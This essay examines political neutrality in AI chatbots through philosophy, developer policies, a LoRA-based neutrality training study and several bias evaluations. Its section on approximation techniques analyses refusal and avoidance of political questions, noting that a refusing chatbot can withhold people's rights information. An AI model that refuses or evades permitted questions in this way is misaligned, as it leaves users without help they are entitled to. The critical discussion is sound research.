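Philosophers have discussed neutrality mainly as a duty of governments. John Rawls wrote in 1993 that it may mean the state does nothing "intended to favor or promote" one comprehensive doctrine over another. A comprehensive doctrine is a person's overall view of right and wrong and of how to live. A developer would satisfy this neutrality of intent by not trying to win users over to a side, even if the chatbot's answers happened to do so.

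Neutrality of effect is much more demanding, because the answers must not help one side more than another. Suppose a chatbot gives the arguments for and against a higher minimum wage equally well. If most users know the argument about low pay but not the one about lost jobs, the answer will probably move more of them against the increase. To prevent this, the developer would have to weaken one of the arguments, which is hard to call fair. Rawls thought that a state could not be neutral in its effects, because any set of institutions helps some ways of life gain followers.

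The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, a critic of state neutrality, argued in 1986 that neutrality can be a matter of degree. On this view, some chatbots can be less biased than others even though none is perfectly neutral.

Neutrality of treatment is easy to observe, unlike neutrality of intent or effect. Anyone can ask a chatbot for an essay in favour of a higher minimum wage, then for one against, and compare the two. A model that treats the requests alike is neutral in this sense, regardless of what its developer intended or what its readers later decide. Developers mostly promise this kind of neutrality, though their wording is often less precise.

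### What developers promise

OpenAI publishes its intended model behaviour in the Model Spec, first issued in 2024 and revised since. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the first version's defaults, including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". By February 2025, the Model Spec included both an instruction to be objective and one to present perspectives from any point on an opinion spectrum, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. A model can follow both by answering impartially until someone asks it to argue a case.

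In 2026 OpenAI explained when ChatGPT may depart from these defaults. It may infer a user's preferred tone from the conversation, but it should give up truthfulness or objectivity only when a user or developer explicitly tells it to. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages, the instructions a company places before a conversation, to "intentionally compromise objectivity" in ChatGPT. Because this promise covers only intent, it rules out a secret order to favour a party but not a lean that the model has picked up from its training data.

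Anthropic's constitution says that Claude should by default be fair and trustworthy in the eyes of people across the political spectrum and, like most professionals who deal with the public, keep unsolicited political opinions to itself. Claude should also use neutral terms where possible and make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. Businesses that build products on Claude can turn off this default of balance, for instance to help students practise debating. Claude may decline to give an opinion, but the constitution forbids "deliberately vague or noncommittal answers" meant to avoid controversy. Anthropic also admits that its ethical aims for Claude are "not fully neutral" between philosophical positions.

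Anthropic puts some of this into practice through character training, in which reinforcement learning rewards answers that better match a list of written traits. One trait is to discuss politics "as objectively and fairly as possible", another is to do so in "an objective and balanced way", and a third is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Anthropic prefers the term "even-handedness", but it also calls its test of even-handedness an evaluation of "political neutrality", the phrase Fortune (2025) used in its report.

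These words would ask for different things in an answer about the minimum wage.

| Word | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Objective | Report the evidence on pay and jobs, whichever side it helps |
| Balanced | Give supporters and opponents similar room |
| Neutral | Favour neither side |
| Even-handed | Help an opponent as well as a supporter who makes the same request |

An answer can meet one of these standards and fail another. If the evidence on jobs pointed strongly one way, an objective account of it would look unbalanced. Giving equal room to both sides on whether humans cause climate change would be balanced but misleading, an error known as false balance. A chatbot that writes a passionate essay for whichever side asks is even-handed, although neither essay is balanced. A developer who rewards a model for being "objective and balanced" therefore leaves the human or automated scorer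 to choose between the two when they conflict.

Anthropic also trains Claude to respect "the importance of traditional values and institutions" alongside more progressive views. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* treats this trait as evidence that the company is bringing Claude into line with current political demands in the United States, where the Trump administration has campaigned against "woke AI". Anthropic says it has trained models on traits of this kind since early 2024, before that administration took office, which counts against part of the charge. But it published the traits during the administration's campaign, and it is hard to claim that a trait naming traditional values has no political content.

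### Is neutrality impossible?

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as impartiality, or not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue on philosophical and technical grounds that no AI system can achieve it. Most of their premises show only that perfect neutrality is impossible, but the premise about silence, if it is right, also counts against trying to get closer to it.

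One premise is that neutrality itself rests on values, because anyone who defends it ranks tolerance and civility above other values. This is true, so a chatbot cannot be neutral between people who want a debate and people who want their opponents silenced. But supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage can both accept tolerance. A football referee is committed to the rules and still favours neither team. Fisher and colleagues similarly concede that neutrality of justification may be possible for those who accept such values. Under this principle, nobody should justify political arrangements by claiming that one idea of the good life is superior. The premise therefore limits whom a chatbot can be neutral between, but does not rule out neutrality between the sides of most disputes.

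Fisher and colleagues also argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderates between left and right hold a political position too. A chatbot that always recommended the middle figure for the minimum wage would be siding with them. This argument is decisive against always choosing the middle position. It is weaker against a chatbot that recommends no figure and explains the case for each, because that chatbot takes no position on the spectrum.

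Even a chatbot that recommends nothing must still choose its words, and some of those choices have no neutral option. In an answer about abortion, "unborn child" suits one side, "fetus" sounds cold to many on that side, and perhaps no term is acceptable to everyone. A developer can reduce the number of such choices, or have the chatbot say that the terms are in dispute, but can't eliminate such choices entirely.

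The premise about silence is that inaction favours the stronger side. Fisher and colleagues cite arguments that staying neutral has made racism in the United States worse, and that neutrality in international conflicts often benefits the stronger nation. This is a serious objection to a chatbot that refuses to discuss politics. If migrant workers ask whether their employer may pay them less than the legal minimum, and the chatbot refuses to answer because the question is too political, the employer benefits. Raz's point about degrees does not help here, because refusing more consistently would not make the chatbot's effects more neutral.

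Unlike silence, however, an informative answer can give the weaker side information it lacked. The chatbot can tell the workers what the law is and explain the arguments for changing it. The premise also assumes that any failure to help the weaker side favours the stronger one. A developer who accepted this would have to decide which side is weaker in every dispute and then compensate. On abortion, both sides have presented themselves as defending the powerless. The premise rules out neutrality of effect, and refusal as a way of achieving it, but it does not rule out equal treatment. The central question in the case for deliberately giving weight to marginalised viewpoints is whether equal treatment is enough when the sides have unequal power.

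The technical premise is that training data and raters carry leanings, more often by accident than by design, and that fine-tuning passes these on to the model. Even a model that was neutral on average could sometimes give a slanted answer, because it chooses at random from a range of likely words. The experiments described earlier support the claim that models absorb such leanings, but they also show that developers can change them. Liu and colleagues removed an existing party preference with a second round of training on balanced examples. The premise is therefore a good reason to expect some remaining bias, but the amount could vary between models.

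Finally, Fisher and colleagues argue that nobody could verify that a system was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and outsiders cannot know what its makers intended. This is a fair objection to claims of neutral intent or effect, but not to the claim that a system treats the sides neutrally. Researchers can check that by swapping the sides in a request and comparing the answers, at least for the sides they have thought to include.

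Fisher and colleagues follow Raz and propose that developers aim for "approximations" of neutrality rather than give up on it. This makes sense if neutrality means equal treatment, because the difference between how a chatbot treats two sides can shrink towards zero. If neutrality were instead a place on the political spectrum that does not exist, no chatbot could get closer to it.

### Eight approximations and their costs

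Four of the techniques that Fisher and colleagues propose apply to a single answer. The simplest is refusal, which takes no side and is easy to understand, but frustrates users and can keep them from learning about their own rights. Refusal also becomes a form of bias if a chatbot refuses one side more often than the other.

Avoidance means giving a related reply that doesn't answer the question. A chatbot asked what share of a budget should go to schools might reply that schools serve students between the ages of 5 and 18. Fisher and colleagues define avoidance formally as giving an answer that is more than a set distance in meaning from the one the user wanted, so by definition the user doesn't get that answer. Avoidance can also introduce bias. A reply that schools currently receive 30% of the budget is factual, but some users will take it as an endorsement of that figure.

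The third technique, reasonable pluralism, is to present all reasonable viewpoints. This gives users the most information, but it makes answers long, requires somebody to decide which views are reasonable, and risks treating weak claims as equal to strong ones. With output transparency, the chatbot may take a side if it labels the answer as slanted, for example with a bias score or an explanation. The label does not remove the slant, and when Fisher and colleagues wrote, there was no established classifier for political bias that could produce it.

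Other techniques concern a system's behaviour across many conversations. One is uniform neutrality, which means giving users much the same answer to the same question, whoever they are. A person in a conservative state and a person in a liberal one should get equally useful instructions for registering to vote. The rule also covers comparable subjects, so the chatbot should express similar sentiments when asked how it feels about Trump and about Obama. But a system that gives everyone the same slanted answer is uniform and still biased. A uniform system also cannot tailor advice to a user who wants help choosing a candidate.

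In reflective neutrality, the reverse approach, the system adopts each user's own bias. The name comes from therapists who repeat a patient's thought back to stay neutral. This approach gives users what they want but may entrench their views, and storing a model or a set of instructions for each user is expensive. System transparency requires the developer to publish the system's leanings and their likely sources. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would, for instance, show economic and social leanings separately, with different labels for different countries. But they cite evidence that a biased model can influence even people who know about its bias.

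The last approximation, neutrality through diversity, relies on many systems with different leanings, much as a country can have newspapers with different political views. Fisher and colleagues compare this to the "marketplace of ideas" associated with the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. The approach fails if most systems lean the same way, as Fisher and colleagues say most did in 2025. Contradictory answers may also confuse people who consult several systems.

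Fisher and colleagues judged each technique on five criteria. The verdicts are their own assessments rather than experimental results.

| Technique | Useful | Safe | Clear | Fair to all views | User in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Avoidance | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reasonable pluralism | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Output transparency | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
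| Uniform neutrality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reflective neutrality | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| System transparency | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Diversity across systems | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Every technique that Fisher and colleagues rate as safe takes control away from the user, so a developer choosing from their list has to decide how far to trust users with partisan material. Three of the eight techniques (reflective neutrality and both kinds of transparency) also fail on fairness, which Fisher and colleagues define as the impartial treatment of all viewpoints. That is nearly their definition of neutrality. It would be clearer to describe these three as alternatives to neutrality, since they tell users about a bias or match it to them without reducing it.

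A developer can combine techniques, for example with a decision tree that gives a direct answer to "Where can I vote?" and several views on a question of political opinion. The difficulty is sorting the questions. Fisher and colleagues wanted direct answers to questions about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views 69% of the time and avoided the questions another 17% of the time. A chatbot that has learned to be careful about politics may treat a ban on slavery as one opinion among several. The models tested are now old, and one of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o, sorted all the answers. Human checkers agreed with its labels 75% of the time.

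### Training a model with 300 answers

*Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train neutrality into a model rather than just ask for it. The definition of neutrality comes from Wikipedia, where editors are expected to describe disputes without engaging in them. The team, all at Google or its subsidiary Google DeepMind, applied it to PaLM 2, an older Google model.

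They began with a small set of carefully written answers. Four writers of different religions, from three countries, covered 89 American controversies, including abortion, the minimum wage and the drinking age. They researched each topic, drafted answers and criticised one another's work, usually over one to three rounds. The team dropped answers that hadn't been approved after two revisions. Every writer reported some distress or loss of motivation. The writers also produced deliberately one-sided answers, which they found quick and rather enjoyable to write.

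Fourteen raters then scored the answers from 0 to 5 for neutrality, and each answer's final score was the average from three to five raters. On the drinking age, an angry argument for lowering it scored 0. A passage that mentioned only the movement for change and the lower limits in other countries scored 2, and an answer that explained both main positions scored 4. Of the 300 answers in the final set, 172 scored at least 3, which counted as neutral, and 132 of those scored 4 or more.

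The definition differs from Wikipedia's in two ways. Answers are only one or two paragraphs long, and scientific arguments do not take priority over emotional or spiritual ones, because Hoffmann and colleagues wanted readers to feel that their view was represented. They excluded topics with a scientific consensus and topics that put some people's dignity in question. But their list includes gay marriage and the teaching of creationism in schools, which some people would exclude on those grounds.

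With so few examples, retraining the whole model risks teaching it to memorise them. Hoffmann and colleagues used low-rank adaptation instead, which freezes the original weights W and learns a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

B and A are narrow matrices, four columns and four rows wide in this case. For a weight matrix of 1,000 by 1,000, training would adjust 8,000 numbers instead of a million. The best version was trained in three steps:

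1. Supervised fine-tuning on the 132 best answers taught one such correction what a good answer looks like.
2. All 300 answers and their scores trained a second correction, which turned a copy of PaLM 2 into a reward model. It scores one answer at a time for neutrality, whereas the usual reward model learns from choices between pairs.
3. Reinforcement learning then trained the model from the first step to write answers that this reward model scores highly.

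The one-sided answers are useful in the second step because a reward model must learn which answers to score low. The team also preceded each question with an instruction to give a fair and proportionate account of all significant views from reliable sources.

The test combined ten question templates with the 89 topics and 30 new ones. Some templates were neutral and others were worded to elicit agreement, such as "I support [topic], what about you?" Google's Gemini 1.5 judged whether each answer was neutral, contained supporting details or oversimplified the issue. These are the results for the new topics.

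| Version of PaLM 2 | Neutral | Supporting details | Oversimplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, no instruction | 43% | 55% | 27% |
| Instruction only | 80% | 31% | 57% |
| Instruction and supervised fine-tuning | 98% | 66% | 31% |
| Instruction and reinforcement learning | 84% | 49% | 19% |
| Instruction and both kinds of training | 99% | 86% | 9% |

Telling the model to be neutral made its answers much more neutral but also much less substantial. Supervised fine-tuning produced nearly all the remaining gain in neutrality, and reinforcement learning then added substance. Reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first did little better on neutrality than the instruction alone. The final model did as well on new topics as on familiar ones. Models that had all their weights retrained did worse, and their answers were much less detailed on new topics.

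The last rise, from 98 to 99%, means little by itself because Gemini's verdicts disagreed with the human labels about 5% of the time. The improvement in detail is large enough to take seriously, although a model judged that too. A greater weakness is that Gemini received almost the same definition of neutrality as PaLM 2, so the test measured how well the model followed that definition. Hoffmann and colleagues did not ask supporters and opponents of each policy whether they found the trained model's answers fair. They report the writers' religion, race and sexual orientation, but not their politics. They also acknowledge that they have not settled how neutrality should be defined.

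Answers can also get details wrong. One sample answer from the final model misstates a 2019 Supreme Court ruling on partisan gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour a party. According to the answer, the Court ruled that the practice is not unconstitutional, but it held that federal courts cannot decide such claims. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that their method does not fix the model's tendency to make things up, and a calm, neutral tone may make such errors harder to spot.

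The method's raters also scored an answer's neutrality regardless of what the user had asked for, a choice that OpenAI and Anthropic have made differently. When a test question included the statement "I oppose online anonymity" and a request for arguments against it, one of the tuned models supplied them and then added arguments in favour. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, and do the same for the other side. A student preparing one side of a debate would find Anthropic's approach far more useful.

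## How neutrality is measured, and what the tests find

Hoffmann and colleagues used one language model to rate the neutrality of another. A more direct test is to ask people on both sides of a dispute what they think of a chatbot's answers. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with 7,434 Americans in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* and found that a short answer with one paragraph for each side satisfied both sides about equally.

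Researchers and journalists have also asked readers which party an answer favours, or checked which side's arguments it contains, and the results can look contradictory. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, Washington Post, 2026) found that the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing tasks before that year's Swedish election and found that another OpenAI model produced mostly neutral text.

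### Maximum equal approval

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposed that an answer to a controversial question should win approval from as many people as possible on each side, and from the same percentage of each side. He called this standard "maximum equal approval."

The formal version compares all the answers y that a chatbot could give to a prompt x. Write s₁(x, y) for the approval an answer receives from one side and s₂(x, y) for its approval from the other. An answer is on the Pareto frontier, P(x), if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer, y*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

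y* = argmin over y in P(x) of |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

Some invented scores for a question about the minimum wage show why the definition needs the frontier as well as the gap.

| Answer | Supporters | Opponents | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to discuss it | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | No |
| Argues for a rise | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Argues against a rise | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.30 | Yes |
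| Gives both cases | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 | Yes |

The refusal has no slant, and its gap is the smallest of the four. But neither side likes it, and both prefer the answer that gives both cases, so it is not on the frontier. An answer can therefore have no slant and still fall short of maximum equal approval.

Along the frontier, one side's approval can rise only if the other's falls, so the two can be equal at only one point. That point exists if the frontier has no breaks and each side has some answer that it likes more than the other side does. Developers could also measure imbalance by the ratio of the two scores, or pick the answer whose lower score is highest, which is the Rawlsian rule from the consensus experiments applied to sides instead of individuals. All three rules choose the same answer when a point of equality exists. Researchers can only test a limited number of answers, so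 the rules might lead to different choices in practice, but Stray and colleagues found that the choice of rule made little difference to their results.

Stray and colleagues measure approval rather than persuasion because they take the purpose of neutrality from the theory of conflict mediation, in which a neutral party keeps the trust of both sides. Stray rejects neutrality of effect, in which a chatbot would leave everyone's voting intentions unchanged, because the chatbot would have to hide facts that ought to change people's minds. Stray and colleagues would rather have one source that opponents both trust than several that each serve one camp. They do not want every AI system to be neutral, and accept that there are good arguments for some that campaign for a cause.

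Approval also falls when an answer is too long or includes something readers object to. OvertonScore measures how many of the reasonable views an answer covers, so adding views can only raise it.

### What both sides approved of

Stray and colleagues published their results as a dataset, PARETO. They chose 20 issues on which Americans disagree because of their values, including abortion, gun control and immigration, and found a standard survey question for each. Participants' answers determined which side they were on. On abortion, one side thought it should be legal in all or most cases, and the other thought it should be illegal in all or most cases.

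Defining sides by issue avoids assuming that everyone is consistently liberal or conservative. Many participants held mixed views, and their positions on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the general liberal-conservative divide.

The 200 prompts, ten per issue, were lightly edited Reddit posts ranging from neutral questions to angry statements for or against a policy. Five models answered every prompt with minimal instructions: GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 (without its reasoning mode) and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which had a short paragraph per side and a last sentence acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. Each prompt therefore had eight answers, for a total of 1,600.

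All five models now have successors, and the Post was already testing GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 in June 2026, so the scores for default answers describe older versions. The result for the balanced format may hold for longer, because it depends more on the instruction than on the particular model.

Each participant read one answer on each of four issues without knowing which model had written it or how. They rated how much they agreed with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response". That produced 208,152 ratings, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). The table gives average approval across the 20 issues. Its last column shows how often each kind of answer best met the standard, meaning it was on the frontier of the eight and had the smallest gap.

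| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Closest to maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% of issues |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

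Liberals liked four of the five default answers more than conservatives did, and the gap was largest for GPT's. The exception, Grok's, had as small an average gap as the balanced answer, but on 19 of the 20 issues some other answer pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. Grok's average also combines large gaps in opposite directions. Liberals liked its answers more on abortion and a universal basic income, and conservatives liked them more on deportation and taxing the wealthy. A small average gap therefore doesn't show that a model is neutral on each issue.

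Each side's approval of the balanced answer was less than 10% below its approval of an answer that argued only that side's case. When participants rated whether the answer was fair, the drop was at most 2%. Stray and colleagues conclude that even partisan users might be satisfied with a balanced chatbot. The experiment supports this only in part, because nobody had to choose between two chatbots, and someone who could switch to one that always agreed with her might well do so.

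The averages also hide two large exceptions. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one-sided conservative answer. On moving money from the police to social services, liberals' approval fell by 14%. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to readers who object to any mention of the other side, since every balanced answer gave each side a paragraph. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Readers may also have found one paragraph for their side weaker than a whole answer. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

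Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. Stray and colleagues call this high approval, but it would be safer to say that opponents found the balanced answers acceptable. On the study's scale, 0.5 is the midpoint and 0.75 means "agree", so 0.60 is less than halfway from indifference to agreement. Even the best answers rarely averaged more than 0.70 with either side.

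The study collected 29,736 readings of 1,600 answers, or about 19 readers per answer from both sides combined. That is a small sample for any single answer, so the researchers compared the eight kinds of answer issue by issue, averaging over the ten prompts. A format that does best on average could still be the wrong reply to a particular person, and approval did fall when the prompt was politically charged, especially for the default answers.

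### Which party does an answer seem to favour?

A year earlier, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked Americans to compare the slant of the answers in pairs. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgements by 10,007 people. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views.

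*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times that of Google's. The models from xAI, which its owner Elon Musk promotes as unbiased, had the second strongest. On average, readers' ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reports that readers saw OpenAI's o3 as leaning towards the Democrats on 27 of the 30 topics and as having no slant on the other three.

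One model, from Alibaba, wrote that the United States should abolish the death penalty because it gives people no second chance. Readers saw this answer as left-leaning, and it did not mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter crime. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, readers found the answers less biased and of higher quality, and said they were more likely to trust them. An instruction had also made PaLM 2 more neutral in the experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues, but it made the answers thinner.

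Asking readers whether an answer is slanted has an advantage over asking whether they approve of it, because approval may just reflect agreement. When a Democrat says that an answer favours the Democrats, hostility to the other party doesn't explain the rating. But a refusal can score perfectly on slant, and some disputes don't divide readers by party.

### Tests by the developers

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all run their own evaluations. Anthropic told the Post that it tests Claude for bias before every launch, and OpenAI said it works to "measure and reduce political bias". Stray and colleagues object that the three companies disclose too little about their methods and don't define words such as "balance" and "bias" rigorously. They add that all three evaluations cover only the American divide between liberals and conservatives, and that none of the companies tests its results against human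 ratings.

The most serious of these complaints is the lack of human raters, because an automated judge may have its own leanings. But a company needs a test it can repeat for every new version of a model, and Hall told Harrison that surveys as large as his are too expensive to run regularly.

### Thirty words or an essay

The Post reused Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's questions but told each model to answer in 30 words or fewer. Schaul then marked by hand whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the versions tested, and Business Today gives the full breakdown for four of the six models.

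| Model | Left-leaning only | Both | Right-leaning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab promotes as a model built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. These percentages rest on few answers; GPT-5.5's 3% was a single reply. To check them, Schaul asked every model each question five times, and the shares stayed fairly stable. A small OpenAI model sorted the repeated answers, and its categories matched the reporter's 98% of the time.

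The Decoder criticises the division into left and right, because on some of the topics a right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights. To score well, a model has to offer arguments for such positions too. When asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour, which the scoring counts as balance.

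Bruinsma and colleagues tested a much wider range of tasks. They took 97 policy proposals from three Swedish voting guides, which match users to parties, and added ten of their own. They combined these 107 proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as an opinion piece, a speech or a policy briefing, and asked for each text in a neutral form and in forms that called the proposal a good or a bad idea. Six models produced about 148,000 texts in Swedish. Each text could be up to 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments) long, enough for a short essay.

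Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the texts by how strongly they supported or opposed the proposal. The next table covers only the neutral requests and shows, for each model, the number of proposals for which at least half the texts fell into the same category.

| Model | Neutral | Supportive | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 7 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 | 55 |
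| Mistral Large 2512 | 22 | 31 | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 | 58 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 | 48 |

A model that supports a proposal isn't necessarily leaning left, because the list includes both "Lower taxes" and "The rich should pay more tax", and a model could write favourably about both. No model opposed any proposal more than half the time, but this may have more to do with the requests than the models. Bruinsma and colleagues give as an example of a neutral request one for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro" (in translation), and a writer who took it literally would argue for the euro.

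Grok differed from the others mainly on migration, crime and gender. On a scale from −2 (opposed) to +2 (in favour), it scored −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, while the other five averaged +0.83. It also scored in favour of requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants; the others scored close to zero.

The researchers compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, the largest party, but the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. Even reliable differences would be a poor test of neutrality. The voting guides record each party's answer as −2, −1, +1 or +2, with no zero, so a model that wrote perfectly balanced text would be at least one point from every party on every question. It would be closest to whichever party had given the mildest answers.

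The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports a Danish test by Stephanie Brandl and colleagues, who found that the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for. A chatbot can therefore write balanced text about policies and still favour certain parties when a user asks for a recommendation.

### Why GPT looks slanted in one test and neutral in another

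| Test | OpenAI model | What it wrote | Who scored it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | Several, including o3 | Answers to American policy questions | 10,007 Americans | Strongest left slant of eight companies |
| Stray and colleagues | GPT 5.4 | Replies to Reddit posts | 7,434 Americans | 0.72 from liberals, 0.60 from conservatives |
| Schaul | GPT-5.5 | 30-word answers to American policy questions | A reporter | 80% left-leaning only |
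| Bruinsma and colleagues | GPT Chat Latest | Essays, speeches and posts in Swedish | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Neutral on 77 of 107 proposals |

The most obvious difference is length, since thirty words leave room for one argument with a reason, or two without. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that Claude normally has more space for context when it discusses politics. But Gemini included both sides 93% of the time, so the limit does not force a model to pick one. It may mainly show which argument a model would put first. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall used the same instructions with a higher word limit, and readers still found OpenAI's models the most slanted, though those were older versions.

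The results also depend on the task. Asked whether the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision on election spending should stand, GPT-5.5 said it should be overturned. That question invites a verdict, while a request for a policy briefing invites a survey of the arguments. But some of the Swedish tasks asked for advocacy, which makes GPT's neutrality there more surprising. The same model usually complied when a prompt called the proposal a good or a bad idea, so the neutrality did not come from a general reluctance to argue.

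The difference in country may explain part of the gap. Sweden has higher taxes and more generous welfare than the United States, so a position that sounds left-wing to an American may be ordinary in Sweden. Bruinsma and colleagues cite an earlier study that used similar writing tasks on American issues and found all its models closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans, so longer texts don't make a lean disappear.

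The models were also different. GPT Chat Latest is a label that OpenAI can point at a new model at any time, and the version the Swedish team tested, from May 2026, was not necessarily the same as GPT-5.5. OpenAI and Google both told the Post that they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. The Post had sent its questions directly to the models with its own instructions, so a ChatGPT user might see different answers. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) acknowledges that the Swedish team did not test long conversations or chatbots that know a user's history.

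Finally, the scoring differed. Under the Post's rules, a single right-leaning argument, however weak, moved an answer from "left-leaning only" to "both". In the Swedish study, an answer that overwhelmingly favoured one side was classed as favouring that side even if it included a caveat, but descriptive or unclear text counted as neutral. A page explaining how Swedish property tax works would therefore count as neutral, although it doesn't present anyone's case.

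None of these studies changed one factor at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributes. The PARETO scores suggest that the lean is real but smaller than the Post's 80% implies. Among Americans who saw them, GPT 5.4's default answers had a gap of 0.12 between the sides, less than half the 0.28 gap for answers it deliberately wrote for the liberal side. A company that calls its chatbot neutral should at least state the country, task and answer length for which it has tested that claim.

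### Neutral as a writer, partial as a judge

Several of these tests used a language model to score another model's text, and developers also use models as raters in fine-tuning. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) found that a model that answers neutrally often doesn't judge neutrally.

One study tested five models on questions about which people disagree, from "Are DACA and the DREAM Act Good for America?", about immigrants who arrived as children, to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. The models took three roles. As answerers, they could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. As judges, they scored two short texts on opposite sides, written by another copy of the same model, and could award a tie. In the third role, two copies debated for three rounds and a third copy picked the winner. The models were fairly neutral as answerers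 but much more likely to take a side as judges and debaters. Judges of debates tended to keep their initial view, whatever the debaters argued.

A judge may prefer one text because it is better argued. Radharapu and colleagues found that reasoning and presentation affected the judges' scores. When the researchers replaced the texts with a bare "yes" and "no", GPT-4o gave both very low scores and showed hardly any preference. But if a model writes stronger arguments for one side and then rates stronger arguments higher, fine-tuning on its ratings will still reinforce its original lean.

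The answering models' neutrality also depended on how the researchers asked. In one trial that didn't offer "debatable" as an option, GPT-4o often picked a side. The models in this study are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed, but developers can repeat the comparison with any new judge.

Models also make mistakes when they sort text by slant rather than choose a winner. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models frequently labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. A developer who used such a model to train away a left-wing lean would penalise some neutral answers and could push the chatbot to the right. The Swedish results depend on similar labelling, and Bruinsma and colleagues had not yet finished checking a sample of 540 texts against human coders.

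Developers could also use PARETO to train a separate reward model on each side's ratings, then reward a chatbot for the lower of the two predicted scores, so that pleasing only one side would not raise the reward. Stray and colleagues suggest a similar method for testing, using simulated survey respondents whose ratings researchers have validated against real ones. That validation would matter a great deal. Hall said in 2025 that an AI could not yet predict users' perceptions accurately, and Chooi and colleagues found that a model's unaided guesses at common ground were a poor fit for simulated conservatives.

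### Limits of approval as a standard

Approval depends on the reader as well as the answer. Suppose conservatives trusted AI less than liberals did and rated every answer 0.1 lower. A chatbot could then equalise approval only by tilting its answers towards conservatives, and the tilted answers would count as neutral under this standard. Stray and colleagues recognise that one side might be less willing to approve, but they found little sign of it. Conservatives rated answers for their own side 0.74 and answers for the other side 0.47, and the corresponding figures for liberals were 0.75 and 0.48. The participants were all Americans from one recruitment site in 2026, so researchers would have to check again in any other population.

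Partisans also tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. Readers might therefore reward a chatbot for presenting the other side's case weakly. Stray and colleagues reply that readers on that side would then withdraw their approval, so each side protects its own arguments. This should discourage obviously weak presentations. It is less certain to protect an argument that most people on its side have never heard, because they won't notice that it is missing.

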